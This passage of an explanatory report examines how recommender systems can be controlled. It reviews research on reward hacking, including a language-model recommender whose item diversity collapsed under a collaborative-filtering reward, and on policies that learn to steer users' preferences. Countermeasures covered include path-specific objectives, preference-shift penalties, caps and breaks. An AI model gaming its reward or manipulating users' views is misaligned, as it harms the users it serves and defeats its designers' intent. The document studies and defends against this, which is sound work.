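Surveys and quality scores apply to one post at a time. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning a reward from judgements about trajectories, which are longer stretches of a user's activity. The method adapts a technique that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences, and it has three steps.

1. A "teacher", who may be a paid worker or a program with fixed criteria, looks at two trajectories and picks the better one.
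2. A neural network learns to give each recommendation a reward such that the preferred trajectory has the higher total. If the network assigns totals of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the teacher will prefer the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 per cent, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the teacher's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the recommender to maximise the learned reward over the long run.

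This solves the problem that nobody can say which video led someone to open an app more often, even though the increase itself is easy to see. Xue and colleagues report that PrefRec beat earlier methods on three long-term engagement tasks.

The teacher in PrefRec judges trajectories by engagement rather than by what users prefer. It favours those in which a user visits more often and consumes more in each session, on the assumption that such a user must be satisfied. The steering plan in the worked example produces this pattern, since clicks start low and then climb, whereas clicks stay flat when only aligned posts are shown. A teacher who looked at the trend would therefore favour the steered user's trajectory.

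The method would also work with Dana as the teacher. She could compare two past weeks of her feed and say which she would rather repeat. Her answers would be scarcer than activity logs and would depend on her memory, but they would be about what she wanted.

### Re-ranking feeds in the field

Several experiments published since 2025 have tested alternative rankings in people's normal feeds. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) reported one of them, the browser-extension experiment on X that Gauthier and colleagues cite. It ran for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, with 1,256 users, and used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. People who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about two points colder. Milli and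 colleagues note that ranking hostile posts lower did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and a "diversified extremity" feed. The third gave less prominence to frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue. It cut people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform, according to weekly surveys and an analysis of about 20 million posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, organised from the University of California, Berkeley, set out to test competing designs with a browser extension on Facebook, X and Reddit.

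These experiments are better evidence about people than the Twitter audit, because participants used the new ranking for days or weeks. They suggest that a platform could remove a good deal of hostility with little loss of enjoyment. They don't show what a recommender would learn if its reward included the new signals, because an extension only applies a fixed classifier to posts that the platform's algorithm has already chosen. Once a platform trains its policy on the classifier's score, the training favours posts that score well, including any that the classifier gets wrong, and people also learn to write posts that score well.

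### When a policy exploits its reward

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as the boat did when it circled to hit the same green blocks. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in product recommendation where the reward was more refined than a click.

A small language model was first trained on Amazon customers' histories to predict each customer's next item. A separate model then used *collaborative filtering* to score how well any item suited a given customer, based on what customers with similar histories had bought. The language model was trained further by reinforcement learning, with these scores as the reward for its recommendations. The scores were specific to each customer and gave useful information even about items the customer hadn't bought.

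The recommendations nonetheless became more alike. The researchers counted how many different items came first in at least one customer's list:

| Recommender | Beauty products (15,750 customers) | Sports products (19,679 customers) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model used directly | 3,407 | 1,356 |
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 840 |
| After training on the scores | 837 | 169 |
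| After training only on each item's average score | 32 | 15 |
| After training on the score minus that average | 1,830 | 699 |

The last two rows come from splitting each score into the item's average over many customers and the current customer's deviation from that average. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 5 and scores 5.5 for Dana, while a rarer one averages 2 and scores 4 for her. The popular shampoo has the higher score, but the rarer one exceeds its average by more (2 against 0.5). A policy can earn a high reward by recommending items with high averages while learning little about the current customer. Li and colleagues conclude that the averages contributed to the collapse, but don't claim that they account for all of it.

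For beauty products, the problem barely showed in the usual accuracy measure. The share of customers whose next purchase appeared in the top ten fell from 8.51 to 8.43 per cent, a difference within the range of chance. Among customers whose next purchase was only moderately popular, that share was between 9 and 56 per cent lower across the four versions of the experiment.

Subtracting the average repaired much of the damage, and also adjusting for the spread of each item's scores repaired more. For sports products, the second adjustment left 1,652 different items in first place and raised accuracy from 4.18 to 4.64 per cent. For beauty products, accuracy fell slightly. The experiments used past purchases and small models, with no live customers, so they don't measure effects on people. They show that a scoring model can rank items well by itself and still be a poor reward. An operator therefore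 has to examine what the trained policy recommends as well as how accurate the reward is.

This correction contrasts awkwardly with bridging, because it discards the user-independent part of a rating, while Community Notes keeps the part that doesn't depend on the user's viewpoint. A feed trained only on general approval would probably converge on a few items that suit everybody moderately well.

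### Satisfaction can also be steered

Li and colleagues could correct their reward because they could measure how it differed from its target. A perfect measure of satisfaction would have no such error, but a long-horizon policy could still raise it by changing the user. Suppose the service asks the partisan in the worked example about every post and ignores her clicks. It records +1 if she wanted the post, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she is indifferent. She says yes to 40 per cent of aligned posts and is indifferent to the rest. She says yes to 10 per cent of opposing posts and no to 50 per cent, and each opposing post still multiplies her liking for aligned ones by 1.1, up to 0.75.

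Showing her 30 aligned posts earns 12 points. Opening with six opposing posts loses 2.4 points, but the 24 aligned posts that follow earn 17.0, for a total of 14.6. Even if she said no to every opposing post she didn't want, the steering plan would still earn slightly more, at 12.2. In this example, the penalty for annoying her reduces the gain from steering but can't eliminate it. All of her answers are honest, and she is more satisfied afterwards with the posts she gets.

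Whether this is bad for her depends on whether her judgement from before or after the steering counts. Afterwards she may say she is glad to have found her convictions, even though she would have objected beforehand. A survey conducted after the steering records only her later judgement. Asking in advance what kind of influence she would accept helps, but it would also rule out changes that people don't expect but come to value, such as an interest in an unfamiliar kind of music. A better measure of satisfaction therefore reduces the harm from misreading users, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but user tampering still has to be controlled through the horizon or a penalty on preference shift.

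### Rules about the objective

A regulator could try to prescribe what the policy may aim for. Albanie and colleagues suggest drawing on *machine ethics*, the study of how to build ethical constraints into machines. The regulator would require a curator algorithm to act consistently with a carefully specified set of ethical choices. It would not ban algorithms that nobody can interpret, because these may often be the most useful. Albanie and colleagues see this approach as a long-term option, because an ethical curator would be extremely difficult to build at present.

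A rule such as "do not exploit loneliness" is hard to build into the reward because a computer has to be able to check it. The system would need to estimate who is lonely and test whether a recommendation takes advantage of that loneliness. Both measures would be proxies, and a policy trained to satisfy them could learn to exploit loneliness in ways the test misses.

China already has a rule of this type in its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 forbids companies from setting up models that violate laws or ethics, for example by inducing users to become addicted or spend excessively, and requires them to review their models regularly. Article 17 requires companies to offer either recommendations that don't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the personal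 tags used for recommendations.

The opt-out resembles the EU's non-profiling option, but the EU has no equivalent to Article 8, which applies to the model whether or not the user has changed a setting. The article also refers to what the model induces, so the authorities don't have to prove what anyone intended. However, the provisions don't define addiction or give a way to measure it. The fine for breaking the article is at most 100,000 yuan (around $14,000) unless another law sets a higher one, but the authorities can also temporarily stop a service from publishing new content.

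Enforcement has relied heavily on campaigns. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies ran one from November 2024 to February 2025. They told platforms to correct practices that trap users in "information cocoons" or encourage addiction, and to make their recommendations more varied. Kuaishou's researchers have continued to publish gains in time spent and seven-day retention, so the company evidently doesn't read Article 8 as a ban on optimising for either.

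A more precise rule could use the gap between how long people plan to spend on an app and how long they actually spend. Allcott and colleagues' work suggests that this gap can be measured. The rule would give companies a reason to help people stop when they meant to. But a company could also close the gap by getting people to plan longer sessions, so the regulator would have to monitor planned time as well as the gap.

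## Control over the horizon and the learning objective

An operator can leave the reward unchanged and alter how the policy learns from it. Training can count fewer of a recommendation's later consequences, ignore those that arise through changes in the user, or penalise the policy for causing such changes.

### The case for a short horizon

In the worked example, a steering post produced a net gain only if the training horizon covered at least nine recommendations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives two reasons why shortening the horizon can prevent harmful influence and one reason why it can backfire.

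A short horizon limits what the policy can learn. If changing someone's tastes takes a hundred recommendations, a learner that counts the reward from only the next ten is not rewarded for changing them.

A shorter horizon also makes influencing users less rewarding. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them all the time if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one gives a reward of −100 and turns him into a believer, and each later one gives 100. The total becomes positive only at the third showing, so a policy that counts only one or two steps gains nothing by showing him the first.

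They prove a general version for systems that can make one permanent change to a user. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. A larger initial loss only lengthens the horizon required. The proof relies on the change being permanent.

But a policy with a short horizon also ignores harms that appear later. Clickbait gets clicks but makes people trust the feed less over time, and a myopic policy is optimised only for the clicks. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

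### When long-run measures protect users

Google found a delayed negative effect of this kind in its search advertising. Showing more ads on a page immediately brings more clicks, but people who repeatedly see poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*.

In an invented example, a search page has two ads and users click each with probability 0.05, which gives 0.10 clicks per search. Adding a third ad raises this to 0.15. Users then lose interest, and the probability falls towards 0.03 per ad, or 0.09 clicks per search. If the decline is exponential and 63 per cent of it happens in the first 30 days, a two-week test would show 38 per cent more clicks than with two ads. Daily clicks would fall below the original level only after about 54 days.

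Running the test for longer does not solve the problem by itself. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect of extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, which can hide the smaller effect of users' learning. They therefore added a *post-period* after the test, in which both groups see identical pages. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups saw during the test.

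A second design measures the change while it happens. Each day, Google picks a new group of users who normally see the standard pages and shows them the extra ads for that day only. It compares them with people who have seen the extra ads for weeks. Both groups see the same pages that day, so they differ only in their past exposure to the extra ads.

These studies usually lasted about three months. Users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, and that level depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google changed its ad auction accordingly in 2011 and cut the number of ads in its mobile interface by about 50 per cent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. Their research paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), suggests that other sites could also show fewer ads without losing money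 in the long run.

Facebook saw a similar reversal with notifications, according to Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023). The company sent a test group only a few notifications for a year. The group's usage dipped at first, then slowly recovered, and after a year the group was using Facebook more than people who received the usual number. The group's satisfaction also rose. A test that ended during the dip would have favoured more notifications.

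Meta (2022) changed what Instagram's notification model estimated, from whether a person would click a notification to whether sending it would change what they did. The old model had selected notifications even for people who would have opened the app anyway. After the change, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

Optimising for long-run engagement protects users less from nuisances they tolerate. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid 82 per cent of the ads for one group, but their active time rose by only 6 per cent over six weeks. The effect on engagement was still small after 19 weeks. The paper also cites a nine-year Facebook experiment in which a 10 per cent increase in ads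 reduced time spent by slightly under 1 per cent. At that rate, users would still see about 9 per cent more ads in total, so a policy that maximised ad views would keep adding them.

This doesn't contradict Google's results, which concern people's willingness to click on ads rather than the time they spend on a site. In another group, the extension replaced each person's targeted ads with ads meant for other people. Active time eventually fell by 13 per cent, so users reacted more strongly to badly matched ads than to the number of ads, which fits Google's finding about quality.

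A longer horizon helps against harms that drive people away, such as clickbait and poor ads, but worsens harms that can keep people on the service, such as steering and habit. A short horizon still lets a policy exploit weaknesses users already have, and A/B tests can reintroduce the later rewards that training left out.

An operator could train the recommender with a short horizon and use long experiments only to reject versions that lower satisfaction. That would detect clickbait without favouring versions that make people visit more.

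### Removing the reward for influence

A *path-specific objective* keeps the long horizon but ignores rewards that reach the policy through a change in the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed it for *delicate* parts of the world, where a reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, because to specify a reward for them, a designer would have to decide which beliefs a feed should produce.

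Let S be the recorded state and θ the user's internal state. An ordinary learner values an action a by

expected reward given (S after a, θ after a)

whereas the path-specific objective uses

expected reward given (S after a, θ after the default action)

The default is what the system would otherwise have done. Suppose that in the worked example the default leaves the user's interests unchanged. The plan that opens with seven opposing posts then scores 0.7 for those posts and 23 × 0.4 = 9.2 for the aligned posts that follow, a total of 9.9. Showing only aligned posts scores 12. The steering plan would still produce 17.95 real clicks, but training does not count the extra clicks.

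Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate how the internal state would have developed:

- a *policy baseline* simulates the user under a policy the designer trusts;
- a *state baseline* applies a rule for how people's interests usually change;
- a *fixed state* assumes that they stay as they are.

Whichever the designer picks, the estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation. Otherwise the policy could earn reward by influencing the baseline.

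The policy can still respond to changes it has no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A learner with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person were still there. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. A feed trained this way would adapt to Dana's interests if they changed, but changing them would not raise its score.

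### What the method needs to know

To compute this objective, the designer needs a causal model of the user that specifies which variables count as delicate, how recommendations affect them, and how they affect later clicks. Some of these variables are psychological and hard to observe.

Experiments can't supply the whole model. Suppose the feed shows Dana an argument about parking. Her click goes into the log, which affects what she sees next and perhaps her interests. To compute the objective, the designer must estimate how she would respond if the log were the one this argument produced but her interests were those she would have had after a different post. No experiment can create that combination. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can identify such effects only one step ahead. Beyond that, the designer needs a simulator or additional assumptions.

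They tested the method on the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests. Their version scored each recommender as if those interests had followed one of the three baselines. Interests then shifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping also slowed the shift at first, but eventually increased it.

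Some shift remained under every method, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change users but doesn't forbid the change, so it is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to suffer from side effects. Their example is a user whose most interesting posts also radicalise her. The policy would show her those posts because she wants to read them now, and she would become more radical even though the policy has no incentive to radicalise her. They say this stability is hard to prove.

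The designer's choice of delicate variables also matters. In the news simulation, users' interests counted as delicate but their loyalty to the service did not, on the assumption that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. On a real service, loyalty can also be habit, and a policy trained under the same rule would still be rewarded for strengthening that habit.

### Forecasting how a feed will change people

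Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, address part of this problem by learning the user model from data. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's past recommendations and choices and estimates her present preferences, as a probability for each possibility.
2. A formula called the *choice model* turns those preferences into the probability that she picks each item on offer.
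3. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. Nobody has to observe the preferences themselves.
4. To forecast a new recommender's effects, a program simulates its recommendations and the user's choices, adds both to her history, and repeats.

The designer must supply the choice model but not the rule for how preferences change. This improves on the simulations in which researchers wrote that rule by hand. The method works only if the records are varied enough to show how people respond to different feeds.

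Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose real preferences they could check. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Its estimates were nearly as good as the best possible ones, which they computed from the simulation's true rules. A somewhat wrong choice model made the estimates only slightly worse. It also made the predictions of choices worse, which an operator could notice.

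### Penalising preference shift

A forecast of how a user's preferences will change doesn't determine which changes are bad, so Carroll and colleagues define *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalise departures from them. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the user's "natural" shift, which they approximate as the change that would occur under random recommendations.

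Let r(u) be the engagement value of the items she chooses, judged by preferences u. For a given safe shift, the distance is

sum over time of [r(her actual preferences) − r(her safe preferences)]

The distance is large if she values the items only because the feed has changed her. Subtracting a share of both distances from engagement and rescaling the result gives an objective of the form

maximise the sum over time of r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜ random)

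Here uₜ stands for her present preferences, u₀ for her initial ones, and uₜ random for those she would have had with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two alternative judgements count. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight.

The weights must be large enough to discourage steering. In the worked example, with only the first two terms and ν₁ = 1, the steering plan still scores higher (17.95 + 9.9 = 27.85) than showing only aligned posts (12 + 12 = 24). Opening with opposing posts gives the higher score until ν₁ exceeds about 3.1. The path-specific objective with a fixed state corresponds here to keeping only the second term.

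In the main experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with and without the penalty, using the simulation's true rules for how users change. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
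| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the most engagement by driving users' preferences into one small region. The items users ended up choosing had almost no value according to their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

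With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both safe shifts. It leads on the sum partly because it was trained to maximise that sum. The columns for the initial preferences and the natural shift show the change more directly.

The penalty reduced engagement by 30 per cent compared with unpenalised reinforcement learning and by 8 per cent compared with the myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but Kuaishou's researchers report usage gains of a few tenths of a per cent as successes, so a company would be unlikely to accept such a loss voluntarily.

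The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation. Users chose more predictably when their preferences lay in certain regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real services may not offer the same opportunity. The experiment shows that a penalty can work where the incentive exists, but it does not measure how strong that incentive is on a real feed.

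A real operator would have to train and evaluate with the learned user model instead of the true rules. In that version, the penalised policy still scored much higher on the true sum, at 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two policies correctly, and its estimate for the penalised policy was nearly right. But it estimated the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, and so badly underestimated the harm done by the more harmful policy.

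### Problems with the baseline

Random recommendations are a questionable substitute for having no recommender, because a random feed also influences people. In the worked example, a feed that picked aligned and opposing posts at random would show about seven opposing posts in the first 14 recommendations. The user's probability of clicking aligned posts would then reach its maximum of 0.75, so under a penalty based on this baseline, her most partisan state would count as natural.

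Using initial preferences avoids that problem but treats every later change as suspect. It also depends on when the record starts, because the feed has already influenced the current preferences of someone who has used it for ten years. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating what such a user wanted when she joined and simulating forward from there, which makes the result depend even more on the learned model.

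### Setting a limit instead of a price

A penalty puts a price on preference shift, and a policy will pay it when the extra engagement is worth more. *Constrained reinforcement learning* sets a limit instead:

maximise expected engagement, subject to expected preference shift ≤ d

A common way to train such a policy is with a penalty whose weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it. The operator chooses how much shift to allow, and training determines the penalty weight needed to keep the policy within that limit.

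A policy may still steer the user as far as the limit allows. Suppose the limit in the worked example allows the user's probability of clicking aligned posts to rise by at most 0.05. One opposing post raises it from 0.40 to 0.44, and a second would take it above 0.45. The best permitted plan therefore opens with one opposing post and yields 12.86 clicks, compared with 12 without steering.

A limit on the average protects individuals even less. Limiting the average rise to 0.05 would still allow the policy to move one user in seven from 0.40 to 0.75 if the other six stayed unchanged. If only a minority of users can be steered, the limit may not restrain the policy at all. Separate limits for each user would prevent this, but they require individual estimates, which are less reliable than averages.

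Industry has some experience with reinforcement learning under constraints. Carroll and colleagues cite *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) among work that has brought significant gains on real services. However, a company has to infer preference shift, while it can count watch time or likes directly. None of the rewards that Google and Kuaishou describe for their live systems includes preference shift.

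Google's post-period comparison is a cruder measure that doesn't require modelling users' minds. A company could return test and control users to the same feed, and decline to launch the recommender if the two groups still behaved too differently. This would detect lasting changes in average behaviour, but it would miss changes that cancel out across users and be too slow to guide training.

### Whose preferences count

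Each of these objectives gives some version of the user authority over the others. Carroll and colleagues examine that choice in their 2024 paper with an extended Markov decision process in which the reward depends on the person's present state of mind. They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the user's at each moment | favours changing her into someone easier to please |
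| Final reward | the user's at the end | ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | the user's at the start | can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | the user she would have become without the system | gives no credit for helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | the user's at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | may permit little beyond inaction |
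| Myopic reward | the user's now, with no regard for later steps | can favour clickbait and limits useful planning |
| Privileged reward | one version of the user that the designer considers correct | someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | every version of her that the system could bring about | may permit only inaction |

A click-based reward belongs in the first row because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, and training adds up these clicks even though the user's tastes change over time.

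In the worked example, the policy steers only because of this mixture. Suppose click probabilities measure how much she values posts. Judged by her initial tastes, 30 aligned posts are worth 12 and the steering plan is worth 9.9. Judged by her tastes after steering, the aligned posts are worth 22.5 and the plan is worth 17.95. Both versions of her would rather have had aligned posts from the start, so the feed should not have steered her, whichever version has authority.

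The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, uses this kind of agreement. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the user would prefer it to having no system. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version of the user without being worse for another.

The second condition is needed here. If "no system" means a random mix of aligned and opposing posts, that mix is worth 7.5 to the initial user and 12.75 to the steered one. The steering plan is worth more to both, so it qualifies as unambiguously desirable. The plan still fails ParetoUD, because showing only aligned posts is better for both versions of the user.

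Before Bob believes conspiracy theories, he never wants to see them, even if he comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he always wants to see them. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. ParetoUD then allows only inaction.

Giving authority to Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out as a sceptic, but if he started out as a believer, the system would have to try to keep him one even if he later changed his mind. Acting on someone's initial preferences can also cause them to lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, but living as a poet makes him hate it. If his original ambition has authority, the system should still keep encouraging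 him.

Rewards alone cannot determine whether the system should influence Bob. If it showed him videos about running instead of conspiracy theories, and he found them tedious at first but later loved them, the rewards could be exactly the same, yet many people would want the system to influence him. An operator who trains a feed for both cases must either withhold both kinds of video or decide which change is good for Bob.

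## Control over what may be shown and how

An operator can also leave the policy as it is and restrict what reaches the screen. After the policy has scored the posts, rules can drop some, move others, limit how often a topic appears, or interrupt the feed. These rules work even if nobody knows why the policy favoured a post, and an outsider can check many of them by looking at the feed. However, the reward stays the same, so training still favours whatever gets the most reward within the rules.

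### Filters, caps and floors

An *exclusion rule* keeps a class of posts out of the feed. In the gambling example, a ban on betting posts would protect the 2 per cent of users with a gambling problem without changing what the others see, because the policy was already showing them cookery. The ban works only if the service can recognise a betting post. Exclusion rules also don't suit posts such as dieting videos, which may be harmless individually but might do harm when someone sees hundreds of them.

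For such posts, an operator can set a *cap* on how many appear, in total or in a row, or a *floor* on the amount of other material. De Pasquale and colleagues define a floor in terms of *exposure*, the total visibility of the positions where a group's posts appear. Suppose a user looks at the five positions on a page with probabilities 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If a rule only requires two posts on unfamiliar topics, the service can put them last, where they get 0.5 of a total exposure of 2.5. To give them an exposure of at least 1, the service has to put one of them at the top or both in second and third place.

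Requiring a minimum level of viewpoint diversity reduces engagement less if the ranking step accounts for the requirement than if the service inserts posts at random. The ranker can select a post that adds a new viewpoint but otherwise suits the user. Finding the best permitted order is hard, because even ten posts have 3.6 million possible orders. A common shortcut solves an easier problem, which gives several rankings and the probability of showing each one. The minimum then holds only on average, so an individual page can fall below it.

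### What a cap removes and what it leaves

Take the partisan user from the worked steering example, whom opposing posts make more likely to click aligned ones. Now add neutral posts, which she clicks as rarely as opposing ones (with probability 0.1) and which don't affect her views. The table shows the plan that yields the most clicks under different rules:

| Rule for the 30 recommendations | Expected clicks | Opposing posts shown | Probability of clicking aligned posts afterwards |
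|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 17.95 | 7 | 0.75 |
| At most three posts of one kind in a row | 15.18 | 7 | 0.75 |
| At most two opposing posts in total | 13.75 | 2 | 0.48 |
| At least ten opposing posts in total | 16.00 | 10 | 0.75 |

The cap on runs prevents the recommender from opening with seven opposing posts. The best plan still allowed spreads those posts over the first 15 recommendations, with aligned posts in between, and the user ends up just as partisan as without the cap.

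The cap slightly increases the relative gain from steering, from 50 to 53 per cent over the best feed without steering, which yields 9.9 clicks under the cap. The feed has to interrupt runs of aligned posts to comply with the cap, and an opposing post does this as well as a neutral one. Each earns 0.1 clicks when shown, but the opposing post also raises later clicks.

A limit on the total number of opposing posts works better here because those posts cause the change. By contrast, any feed that complies with the diversity floor shows her enough opposing posts to make her as partisan as she can become, even if the policy has no incentive to steer her.

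That result depends on the assumption that opposing posts polarise people. De Pasquale and colleagues use a model with the opposite assumption, in which a user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1 and moves part of the way towards the stance of each post. If the feed shows only posts with stance 1 to a user above 0.5, her opinion approaches 1. If one post in five has a random stance instead, her opinion settles at about 0.9 on average, provided it stays above 0.5. If engagement is proportional to opinion times stance, average engagement is then 19 per cent lower than without the random posts. The same floor therefore moderates users in this model but radicalises them in the previous one, and an operator would need evidence about real users to know which effect to expect.

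A cap on runs is better suited to a feed that repeats one topic, since it prevents 30 dieting videos in a row. But a cap of three still allows 23 dieting videos out of 30, with something else after every third one. A limit of one in five would allow only six. Both rules depend on which videos the service counts as similar. If it treats weight loss, fitness and healthy recipes as different topics, a policy can alternate between them, and a user worried about her weight may see little difference.

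### Guarantees on the model of an autopilot

Albanie and colleagues considered a more ambitious constraint, which would guarantee that a curator algorithm avoids certain situations even if nobody can interpret it. They modelled the idea on commercial autopilots. Autopilot designers start with an approximation of the aircraft's physics and derive a control rule that avoids unfavourable regions of *state-action space*, the possible combinations of the aircraft's state and control actions. For some kinds of approximation, the designers can prove that the rule is correct.

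A simple version of such a guarantee defines a safe region of states and checks each action before the system takes it:

allow an action only if f(present state, action) lies in the safe region

Here f is the model that predicts the next state. Every safe state also needs at least one allowed action, or the system could get stuck. For example, an aircraft about to fly too slowly to stay up must still be able to lower its nose in time.

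For the partisan user, the safe region might be any state in which she clicks aligned posts with a probability of at most 0.5. If each opposing post multiplies this probability by 1.1, and the filter is built with that figure, it allows two opposing posts, which raise the probability to 0.48, and blocks a third, which would raise it to 0.53. The idea is attractive because the guarantee holds for any policy behind the filter, however complex.

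Suppose, though, that the true multiplier for this user is 1.2. Two opposing posts then bring her to 0.58, while the filter still calculates 0.48. The proof still holds for the model but doesn't apply to her. Albanie and colleagues acknowledged that long-term guarantees are hard to give for complex policies learned from data, and hoped that better estimates of a neural network's uncertainty, or combinations of simple local models, would help.

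### When the state is a person's mind

De Pasquale and colleagues treat recommendation as a control problem, like flying an aircraft, and their survey shows how much information an engineer would lack. An altimeter measures height directly, but the filter has to infer the user's click probability from her clicks. After 30 aligned posts, an estimate near 0.4 has a margin of error of about ±0.18, which is too wide to determine whether she was still in the safe region.

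How users respond to what they see is also uncertain. De Pasquale and colleagues describe engagement as more complex than their model, because people sometimes engage with posts that offend or enrage them. Friends also influence one another, so a group can drift away from the rest of society even if each member's feed is varied. A filter that models each user separately would miss this.

Users can also leave, which affects any guarantee about averages. In one stylised simulation in the survey, 1,000 users start almost evenly split between two groups. Members of one group receive a recommendation 50 per cent of the time and members of the other 40 per cent. Those who receive none leave, and newcomers tend to resemble the users who remain. The less well-served group eventually shrinks to a small fraction of users. A service that promised to keep its average active user in a safe state could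 therefore meet that promise because the users it harmed had left.

There is also no agreed safe region for a feed. People disagree about which opinions or habits it should keep its users away from, whereas nobody wants an aircraft to stall. Setting a limit on partisanship, as in the example, is therefore a political decision.

Drawing on control theory, De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a fix applied at a single moment may fail because the feedback loop keeps running and can bring the problem back. For fairness and diversity, they prefer a soft constraint, built into the objective and judged over time, to a hard constraint at every step. This loses less engagement but gives up the certainty of a hard constraint.

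A service can guarantee its own actions much more easily than their effects on users. It cannot promise how well its users will sleep, for example, but it controls its own notifications, so it can promise to send none after ten at night and prove that it kept the promise.

### Autoplay, endless scroll and breaks

Several proposed limits concern the interface. *Autoplay* starts the next video without a tap, and *endless scroll* (or infinite scroll) removes the bottom of the page. Both let a user continue without deciding to. A *screen-time break* interrupts the session and prompts the user to decide whether to continue.

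The two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests why breaks could matter. At a moreishness of 0.8, the user watches an average of 4 more items after her reflective self has had enough. A break after five more items that returns the decision to her reflective self lowers the average to about 2.7, and a break after two lowers it to 1.4.

These figures assume that the break works. If a break comes after every five items but the impulsive self dismisses nine out of ten breaks, the average is 3.8 unwanted items, hardly better than with no breaks at all. How easy a break is to dismiss can therefore matter more than whether the app has one.

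The evidence from people is encouraging for limits they choose themselves. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, optional daily limits reduced use by 16 per cent. In Facebook's year-long notification test, sending fewer notifications eventually increased use, which is less encouraging for a regulator who wants to reduce it. Neither experiment tested compulsory breaks.

### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

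A limit can also change what the policy learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022.

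The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to the campaign. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking formula added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder clips. The bonus made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and it ended once the user had been shown one. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed very little of anyone's feed.

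Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2 per cent of the control group. The table gives the difference in use between the groups, whether or not people received a clip:

| Measure | Campaign week | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | roughly +4% to +7% for eight weeks |
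| Total use | +2.18% | about +1% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Live-stream viewing | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

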